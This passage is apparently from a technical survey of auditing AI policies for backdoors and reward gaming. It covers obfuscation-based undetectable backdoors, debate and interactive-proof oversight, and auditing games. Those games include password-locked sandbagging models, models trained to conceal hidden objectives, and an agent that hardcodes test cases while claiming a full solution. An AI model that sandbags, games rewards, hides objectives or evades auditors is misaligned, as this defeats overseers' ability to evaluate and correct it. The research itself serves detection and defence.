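A class is efficiently *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples of any function in the class to produce, with high probability, a close approximation to that function. Such an algorithm can replace the slow prediction method with almost no change to the rest of the proof, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

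A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in an idealised model where programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues use that function to build a class of 2ⁿ functions that look random. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function f* close enough to the original f. They have not found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

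For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key. To build f*, the attacker alters the key so that it still gives the correct output on every input except x* and reveals nothing about the correct output there. The attacker then hard-codes the wrong output for x* into the circuit and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender given both the circuit and the trigger can do only negligibly better than random guessing.

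In this construction, f and f* disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. The defender's difficulty is entirely computational, because the VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits is only polynomial in n and a defender with unlimited time would therefore win almost every game. The difficulty would also disappear if the defender had the original key. Christiano and colleagues compare having that key to having a record of how a policy was trained.

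For some classes, defending is much faster than learning. A *decision tree* asks yes-or-no questions about individual input bits until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a fraction 2^−k of them reach a leaf that depends on k different bits. Christiano and colleagues' defender runs the tree on the given input and raises the alarm if the leaf is too deep.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender accepts a 1% failure rate. The alarm then sounds when an input reaches a leaf that receives at most one input in 100,000, meaning one at least 17 questions deep. The original tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so together they cause false alarms on at most 1% of inputs.

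The defender catches triggers because they reach deep leaves in the backdoored tree. A trigger x* reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the backdoored tree. The share of inputs that reach both is at least the product of the two leaves' shares, and the trees disagree on all those inputs. If ε is below one in ten billion, the two leaves' shares cannot both exceed one in 100,000. The original leaf's share almost always does, so the backdoored leaf must be deep enough to set off the alarm.

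This defence relies on how the tree computes its answer and never runs the tree on another input. Christiano and colleagues call such defences *mechanistic*. They warn that simple versions can fail on richer classes, and they give an example that Thomas Read found. His backdoored formula differs from the original on only one input, yet each possible combination of signals reaches each of its logic gates on at least an eighth of random inputs. A defender who looked for gates in an unusual state would therefore find none when the trigger arrived.

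### The problem that a learned policy poses

Christiano and colleagues identify the random trigger as the flaw in their analogy. The situations in which a deceptive policy misbehaves arise from the network's architecture and training data, not from a random draw. The voting method may therefore succeed in the game only because relearning avoids a randomly placed trigger. A policy relearned from samples might develop the same fault as the original, since similar learning processes produced both. Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defences to transfer better, because such a defence might identify the mechanism a policy uses to detect that it is in training.

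Reward gaming also differs from a planted backdoor in that it need not be rare. Training tends to remove behaviour that lowers the proxy reward, but gaming raises it. If a coding agent games one request in a hundred, ε is 0.01, and by the theorem no defence can guarantee better than chance for a class with a VC dimension above 100. Relearning from the agent's own answers would also teach the new agent to game. This is still an easy case for sampling, because a trusted judge would probably find gaming among the first few hundred episodes. The defendability theorems are more relevant to a policy that games too rarely for a sample to reveal it.

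*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* separates three kinds of detection problem. *Worst-case detection* is the existence problem for an arbitrary network. In *inserted*, or planted, detection, the task from the previous section, the auditor must tell an adversary's networks from honest ones. In *average-case detection*, the auditor must separate networks that can produce the bad output from those that can't, when the networks come from a distribution such as the one a particular training procedure produces.

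Detecting gaming that a policy learned in ordinary training is the average-case problem, which the post conjectures is the easiest of the three. Average-case problems can still be very hard, depending on the distribution, as the layered Gaussian clouds in the previous section show. Nobody has a mathematical description of the distribution of networks that large-scale training produces. That distribution can also change in response to the audit, because a developer who keeps retraining until a policy passes is selecting for policies that pass, whether or not they still game.

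### The no-coincidence conjecture

The most precise statement of hope for the average case is a conjecture about random circuits. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In 2025, Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into the conjecture.

The conjecture uses *reversible* circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random circuit should therefore produce about 1,024 such outputs from these inputs, and the chance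 that it produces none is around e^−1024, or 10^−445.

Some circuits do have the property, for a clear reason. One example is the circuit that flips every bit, which turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture claims that there is always a reason and that it can be written down briefly. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

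- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which most theorists think is false. Allowing V to be wrong about a small share of random circuits makes the claim much weaker. Some errors are unavoidable. If a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest, it has about a 37% chance of having the property by luck. V has to accept the circuits that have it, and will probably also accept many that look the same but don't.

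In auditing terms, an output ending in zeros represents gaming. Property P then means that a policy never games on a large set of inputs, although a random one would do so many times. If the conjecture is true, short advice would exist as evidence of good behaviour even where no short proof does, but finding that advice might take exponential time. The conjecture also limits V's errors only on random circuits, so V could still accept many trained policies that game.

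Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, interpret the conjecture as a measure of what an auditor with white-box access can achieve on average. They argue that its truth would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network, but that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

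They also took a step towards a version for neural networks, which requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they showed that outputs approach independence as depth grows if and only if the activation function (the function that each unit applies to its summed input) is nonlinear and averages zero over Gaussian inputs. The S-shaped function tanh meets these conditions, but ReLU does not, and the outputs of random ReLU networks on different inputs become more alike with depth.

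Their conjecture replaces P with the property that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As stated, this property doesn't seem rare enough. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability 2^−n, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have none. V would have to accept all of these networks, but it is required to reject 99% of random networks. The property would be rare if it covered only half of the output numbers. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

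The original conjecture still appears to be open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025, argues that the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption. The center expects that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. An introduction to *A computational no-coincidence principle* on another site says that the center formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for some time.

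The Alignment Research Center has turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the *matching sampling principle*. Given a short explanation of a network's structure, an algorithm should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one catastrophe. An algorithm that used the conditions' independence could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. One version of the principle also requires a second algorithm that builds the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as the training itself.

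The 2026 account of the center's research reports an algorithm that beats sampling on a simple kind of random network. Trained networks are harder because they contain learned structure, and the center says it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. It accepts that obfuscation would make analyzing the finished weights hopeless in the worst case, so it plans to record structure as training adds it.

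The proposal closest to detecting reward gaming is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which would flag an input when a policy scores well on it for a different reason than usual. The Alignment Research Center researcher writes that this would solve reward hacking if it worked, but that nobody has yet stated it as a well-defined conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

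## What can be guaranteed when detection is too hard?

An auditor doesn't always need to know whether a policy has a hidden behaviour. The auditor can treat every policy so that any hidden behaviour stops working, just as people wash their hands without first looking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) credits this analogy to Or Zamir. Another option is to leave the hard work to the policy or its trainer, which has more computing power. It then has to prove a claim, and the auditor only has to check the proof.

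### Averaging over noisy inputs

The 2022 paper that introduced undetectable backdoors also gives a partial remedy, known as *smoothing*. Instead of running a suspect network h on an input x, Goldwasser and colleagues run it on many copies of x with random noise added, and average the outputs. The noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If h's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the averaged network h̃ satisfies

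|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × (distance between x and x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The noisy copies of x and x′ form two clouds of points. If x and x′ are close together compared with σ, the clouds overlap almost completely, so their averages are nearly equal whatever h does. With σ = 20, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 1 can change the averaged output by at most 0.19. About 74,000 runs are enough to estimate an average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many coordinates the input has.

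This guarantee assumes nothing about h, but smoothing can make the answers less accurate. If the input has 10,000 coordinates, noise with σ = 20 typically moves it by about 2,000, so the smoothed answers stay accurate only if the correct answer is almost constant over that distance. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for evenly spread inputs, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of coordinates and L is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes with distance. In the example, this bound is at most 0.1 only if L is at most 1/40,000. An auditor who doesn't know L can measure the loss of accuracy by sampling.

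Smoothing also needs a limit on the size of the trigger. An attacker who knows σ can choose a trigger that moves the input much further than that. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would then let their signature backdoor survive the noise. An attacker targeting a particular input can also corrupt the network's answers to all nearby inputs, which spoils the average there but barely affects overall accuracy. For a language model, the trigger could be a whole paragraph, and it is hard to say what the limit should be.

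Smoothing certifies that small changes to any input never have large effects on the policy's output. The auditor doesn't need a formal statement of the intended objective, but the guarantee doesn't show that the answers are right. A coding agent that games its reward on one request and on all similar requests would still do so after smoothing.

### Rebuilding an answer from distant inputs

The 2024 defence by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on inputs far from the suspicious one, developing a 1980s idea for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 1,000, but gives wrong results on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 27 + 45, a user can pick a random number, say 600, and have the program compute 27 + 600 and 45 − 600, then add the results, 627 and 445, to get 72. Each of the three calls fails with probability 15%, so the final result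 is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to find out where the program fails.

A *mitigator* for a network is meant to produce an output that doesn't depend on which accurate network the attacker supplied. It can query the network and may also draw examples with correct answers. It is secure if its output is essentially the same as that of a clean model chosen independently of the supplied network. A *local* mitigator cleans the answer to one input, and a *global* mitigator produces a complete clean model.

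The theorems require that the supplied network be accurate on average, which the auditor can test by sampling, and that the correct answers follow a simple pattern, which the auditor usually has to assume. The attacker may choose the input, whereas in the run-time detection game of Christiano and colleagues the trigger is random.

The simplest local mitigator works when the correct answers are close to a linear function of n numbers and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To repair the answer at x*, it picks two random points on a line through x*, runs the network on both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to x*. Each point on its own is a typical input, so the network's output there is probably right even if the attacker has corrupted everything near x*. The mitigator repeats this and takes the median of the results.

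The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the mitigator needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. But the mitigator magnifies small errors by a factor of about n. In high dimensions, both random points usually lie near the far edge of the region, close to each other and far from x*, so a small error in the value at either point tilts the line sharply. A similar method for polynomials of degree k uses k + 1 points on a line and magnifies errors by up to roughly (nk²)ᵏ, which is 160,000 for 100 inputs and degree 2.

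The global mitigator is for yes-or-no functions of n bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of *parities*, each of which records whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. The function is *τ-heavy* if every nonzero weight has size at least τ. An attacker who must keep the network accurate can shift each weight only slightly, so the mitigator can still find the heavy parities by querying the network with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. It then discards the network's weights on these parities and estimates new ones from fresh examples with correct answers.

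These functions include decision trees of depth at most log₂ n, which is ten when n = 1,024. The standard method for learning such trees from random examples takes a number of steps that grows like n^(log n), which is 2¹⁰⁰ here, whereas the mitigator runs in polynomial time. But the theorem applies only if the supplied network is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

Some restriction on the problem is unavoidable. A 2009 theorem by Feldman implies that any mitigator limited to querying the network will, on some distribution of inputs, do no better than training a new model from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that querying is no better than drawing random examples if the correct answers have no structure.

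These guarantees hold regardless of how the bad behaviour got into the network. Mitigation would also remove gaming that a policy learned in ordinary training, if the gaming was rare and the intended behaviour followed one of these patterns. The auditor would need correct answers for a sample of inputs but no formal statement of the intended objective. But a linear formula or a ten-question tree is very unlikely to describe what a coding agent should write, and an agent that gamed often would fail the accuracy condition.

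### Proving how a network was trained

A client who pays another company to train a network can demand proof that the company ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Cryptographers have general methods for such proofs, which let the client check a long computation with much less work than repeating it. As the backdoor in random Fourier features showed, the proof must also cover the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this:

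- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them jointly, using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

Proving that the training followed an agreed program takes considerably more computation than doing the training. The method suits a client who lacks only computing power, since one who relies on the trainer's expertise has no agreed program to check against.

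Verified training proves that the whole policy is what a particular program produces from particular data, random numbers and proxy reward. The proof is still valid if the proxy is flawed and honest training produces a policy that games it. Nobody has to state the intended objective formally, because the proof doesn't involve it. The proof assures an auditor that the policy comes from the distribution that ordinary training produces, and not from an adversary who may have hidden a signature check in it.

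### Proofs that a weak auditor can check

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier, which then accepts or rejects a claim. The proof must be *complete*, meaning an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim, and *sound*, meaning no prover can get it to accept a false one except with small probability.

Suppose a policy has read a million customer complaints and reports that most of them are justified. An expert can judge any one complaint but doesn't have time to judge a million. The verifier asks the policy to write down its verdict on every complaint and confirms that more than half are "justified". The verifier then picks 44 complaints at random and has the expert judge those. If only 40% of the complaints are really justified, the policy must have given a wrong verdict on more than 10% of the million to show a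 majority. Each check therefore finds a wrong verdict with probability above 10%, and the chance that all 44 checks miss one is below 1%. A policy whose verdicts match the expert's always passes.

The policy must commit to its list before it learns which complaints the expert will judge. The conclusion must also be *robust*, meaning that changing a small share of the verdicts would not alter it. If 499,999 complaints were justified, the policy could create a false majority by changing two verdicts, and 44 checks would almost certainly miss both.

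For fully specified computations, interactive proofs can verify the answer to any problem solvable with polynomial memory, a class that contains the whole polynomial hierarchy (this is the theorem IP = PSPACE). A sufficiently powerful prover could therefore convince an efficient auditor that the clause-counting policy never games on any input, even if no short written proof exists. The prover might need exponential time, and the property must be written as a formula.

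The theorem doesn't carry over to computations that call on human judgement, because its proof turns each step into algebra and nobody can do that for a person's verdict. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that efficient verification is impossible for arbitrary computations that consult a black box, such as a human judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi had therefore restricted the problem to robust computations, and Guan and colleagues found a more efficient protocol for those.

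In this protocol, the verifier doesn't have to read the whole list. It saves the AI model's state after the model has computed its verdicts, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state before asking about another. Restoring the state erases the earlier questions, so the model can't adapt its answers to them. In a test with an image classifier in place of the human judge, the verifier called the classifier about 76 times, even for a computation that would otherwise have called it 67 million times. Soundness fails if the model can store information anywhere the verifier doesn't also reset, which could be a problem for agents with access to outside files.

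Each of these proofs certifies a single answer. The auditor needs a formal rule for combining the small judgements into a conclusion, but the judgements can be informal.

*PAC verification*, which Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced in 2021, applies interactive proofs to a whole model. An auditor can estimate a model's error rate by sampling, but not whether another model in the same class could do much better. In PAC verification, an untrusted prover convinces the verifier that the model is close to the best in its class. For some classes, this takes far fewer labelled examples than learning the model would, but for others it takes no fewer. The certificate covers average performance on one distribution, so a certified model may still game its reward in rare cases. The method requires examples with correct answers but no formal statement of the intended objective.

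Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum instead train *self-proving models*, which give an answer together with an interactive proof that it is correct. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 can answer 6 and add that 6 = 3 × 18 − 48. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor must also divide 3 × 18 − 48, so none can be larger than 6. The verifier checks each answer separately and will almost certainly reject a wrong one, even if the model is usually right. But the verifier needs a formal definition of a correct answer. A coding agent could prove that its program meets a written specification, but the specification may leave out something the user wanted.

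Without a formal definition, a person may have to rely on the model's own explanation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that the person accept an answer only if it passes checks that have a bounded chance of passing a false claim. It cites experiments in which judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposite answers than when they had a single AI adviser that was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

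### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI models defend different answers to a question, and a human judge decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long program that one model has written and the other reviews. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a library. The judge then only has to check which version of the library is installed.

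Debate suits questions that alternate between "there is" and "for all". For example, to settle whether some phrase makes a coding agent cheat on every task, one debater names a phrase, the other names a task on which they claim it won't cause cheating, and the judge examines a single run. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that with polynomially many rounds, a judge can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE. Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result holds even if the computation consults human judgement. But it assumes that one debater argues for the correct answer and that both have unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that the theory should concentrate on what models can learn.

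In *doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, an honest debater can win with limited computing power. The first debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, the second points to a step that seems wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a large program, the first debater would have to explain every part of the code in advance. This removes the main attraction of debate, which is that debaters need to expand only the disputed part.

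*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) reports that any debate with an efficient honest opponent reduces to a protocol with a single prover and the same guarantees, where the auditor can in effect play the opponent's part.

### Flaws that nobody can find

If the debaters expand only part of the argument, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments. Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can use a fast primality test to establish that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her ten claims is false. But to identify a false one, he would have to find a factor, and no efficient method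 for that is known. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice defends a true statement and wins.

In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability of being true. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's errors, but only if she named the right direction.

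If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

The protocol must also let an honest Alice win against a dishonest Bob. Bob could give a true claim a low probability and then spread the error so thinly over the subclaims that each estimate looks reasonable. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, however the changes are correlated.

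Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the conclusion, a sixth of all the studies must be overturned, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. The argument is therefore 4-stable, however many studies there are. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, overturning any one of them reverses the conclusion, and ρ is 50. A proof that fails if any of its q steps is wrong has ρ = q, so mathematical proofs with more steps are less stable by this measure.

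If no stable argument is available, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win. In the prime-number example, one false range would overturn the conclusion, so the protocol would reject Alice's argument even if the number were prime, and she would need a different kind of argument.

Under these assumptions, training that reaches the right equilibrium makes Alice answer correctly on all but a small fraction of questions. Several things weaken the guarantee:

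- It holds on average over a distribution of questions and not for each one.
- The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which is already about a billion for ten subclaims.
- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to construct him needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find him some other way.

The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability by conditional probabilities.

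*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to single subclaims, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random to examine further. If Alice falsely claims that most studies are favourable, and says that two thirds of them are, she is wrong about at least a quarter of the studies she calls favourable. If Bob picks one of those at random, he has at least a ¼ chance of picking a false subclaim. Over five such rounds, he picks a false subclaim every time with probability at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions catch Alice with 99% probability. With 99 subclaims in each round, the complete argument would have about 9.5 billion parts.

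This guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that a debate protocol can be substantially more efficient only if it exploits some structure in how people judge, rather than treating human judgement as a black box.

Both protocols use human answers to small questions in place of a formal statement of the intended objective, so their guarantees are only as reliable as those answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem. Even a correct answer may not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater can follow the rules and still disclose, through the transcript, information that it should not.

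## What have audits of trained models found?

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are networks on which every efficient audit fails. Researchers run experiments called *auditing games* to study whether auditors of trained language models ever encounter such networks. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the second.

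### Human auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams in this auditing game found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game included no models that lacked a hidden objective but were built to look suspicious, so it doesn't show how often such teams would raise a false alarm.

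*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added such decoys. The game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, was about *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its true ability from evaluators by scoring below it. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which ones did. The blue team had the weights and test results of all five models and, for comparison, a small model that it knew to be honest.

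In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models on a few correct solutions. It reported these probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
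| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly after the first phase and two after the second. Five models are too few to measure its accuracy, since someone tossing a coin for each would get at most one right 19% of the time. The team probably also exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required it to give each sandbagger a probability of at least 90%.

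The blue team misread the transcripts, trusting a model that was failing deliberately and suspecting one that was not. The red team had trained Cedar to reproduce the output probabilities of a much weaker model unless a password appeared in the prompt, so its deliberate mistakes looked like honest ones. The blue team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Yew was a copy of the trusted comparison model with added layers that did nothing. Because the extra layers made Yew look like a larger model, the blue team expected it to perform better and found its ordinary failures suspicious.

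*Probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, did better. The team trained them to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and their scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests. But in Baobab and Oak they also reacted to double negatives, a habit the red team had added as a distraction. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

The most effective method was to fine-tune a model on a single correct solution and measure how much its test score rose. This exposed Cedar and would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the test where Oak sandbagged, but the team ran out of time to try it on Oak. Some benign models improved too, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on a difficult science test. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train possible sandbagging away without first trying to detect it.

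This test wouldn't expose reward gaming, because it detects sandbagging by a sudden rise in the model's score, and a policy that games its reward already has a high score.

### Automated auditors

Auditing games with human players are slow, and players cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. AuditBench uses a language model as the auditor and tests it on 56 target models rather than one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours for these models, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. In another, a form of reward gaming, the model responds to an impossible programming problem by writing code that handles only the test cases and presenting it as a complete solution.

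The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that revealed nothing or by using a method called KTO, which also penalised answers that confessed.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It wrote 25,000 tokens during each investigation and then made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each target with each of 13 sets of tools, about 11,600 in all. The main results were:

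| Tools | Share of investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the target writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers that the tool begins and the target completes | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to the activations meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

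The three best tools need no access to the weights. In each, a helper model writes up to 100 different inputs at a time. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or changed the activations helped on some targets and hurt on others. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four points. More information about a network can't make the behaviour harder to find in principle, but it can distract an auditor with limited time. For example, the "honesty" tool made targets claim faults they didn't have, and the auditor then used its tokens to follow false leads.

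An audit can also fail because the auditor doesn't follow up a direct clue, as happened with the model that hardcodes test cases. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can interpret more easily, turned up a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right one is hard.

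Every target in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the auditor gets ten guesses. The success rates therefore don't measure how well the same auditor would separate bad models from good ones.

### Detectors built for reward gaming

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, try to detect individual gamed answers while the model is still writing them. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with seven or eight billion weights, one on examples of reward hacking and a control on ordinary instructions. A classifier uses the activations at each token to estimate the probability that they came from the hacking version. The monitor averages these estimates and raises an alarm if the average is at least one half.

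Wilhelm and colleagues also tested the monitor on versions trained on data with 5% to 90% hacking examples. They compared its alarms with GPT-4o's labels for the finished answers, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of gamed answers that the monitor catches. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.96 for every version trained on any hacking examples.

An F1 score doesn't determine the false-positive rate. The comparison treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth, so it can't show whether the monitor catches gaming that GPT-4o misses. The classifier was trained on labels that recorded which model version produced the activations, not whether a particular answer was gamed, so it may partly recognise the training data.

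In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies against learned reward models in three settings, where a policy could raise its score by agreeing with users who were wrong, writing at length, or exploiting visible tests in coding tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of gaming on the coding tasks from 3.8% to 56.9%.

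Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) trains two systems against each other. The *Hacker* is a policy that learns to get a high reward without being caught. The *Auditor* is a classifier that learns to catch it by reading the reward model's activations. The idea is that these activations may contain information that distinguishes a good answer from an exploit but is lost when the reward model reduces them to a single score.

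Beigi and colleagues tested this on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The rewards averaged 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits, so they barely distinguished the two groups. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave the genuine answers an average score of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21.

The Auditor's false-positive rate was 4.4% for length, 5.6% for coding and 6.8% for agreement with users, and it missed between 5% and 9% of exploits. At these rates, most alarms are correct when half the answers are gamed. But if only one coding answer in a hundred were gamed, 10,000 answers would produce about 95 correct alarms and 554 false ones, so about six alarms in seven would be false.

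The paper also reports a less favourable result, an average AUC of 0.82 for the Auditor over the three settings. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine answer, so guessing would give 0.5. A detector with the error rates above would have an AUC of at least 0.85 in every setting, so the two results can't describe the same test data. Because the genuine answers came from the data used to train the reward model, the Auditor may have partly learned to recognise that source.

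Better evidence comes from using the Auditor in training. When Beigi and colleagues cut the reward for answers the Auditor rated as suspicious, gaming on the coding tasks fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, and the share of problems solved on held-out tests rose slightly. The best competing method, which retrained the reward model on the Hacker's exploits, left gaming at 32.3%. But 18.4% is almost five times the rate before reinforcement learning.

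ARA needs access to the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to do without it by reconstructing the reward from behaviour, which is known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. They use samples from the policy before and after training. In the usual form of training, which penalises the policy for moving too far from where it started, the best possible policy satisfies

reward(x, y) = β log [P_after(y | x) / P_before(y | x)] + c(x),

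where x is the prompt, y is the answer, β is the strength of the penalty and c(x) doesn't depend on the answer. An answer that training made much more likely must have earned a high reward. Instead of computing these probabilities, IR³ trains a network to pick out the one answer from the trained policy among four from the original. The network's scores then serve as the reconstructed reward. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89.

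A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into features, and IR³ marks those that contribute unusually much to known examples of gaming. The resulting detector had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 in three settings. The original reward scored 0.68 to 0.72 as a detector, and simple rules written for each setting scored 0.58 to 0.79. (An AUC, like an F1 score, doesn't fix a false-positive rate, which depends on where the auditor sets the alarm.)

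The reconstruction shows what training encouraged, but not whether the designers wanted it. To determine that, the method needs about 100 to 500 known examples. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement limits its use against unanticipated kinds of gaming.

### From planted to learned behaviour

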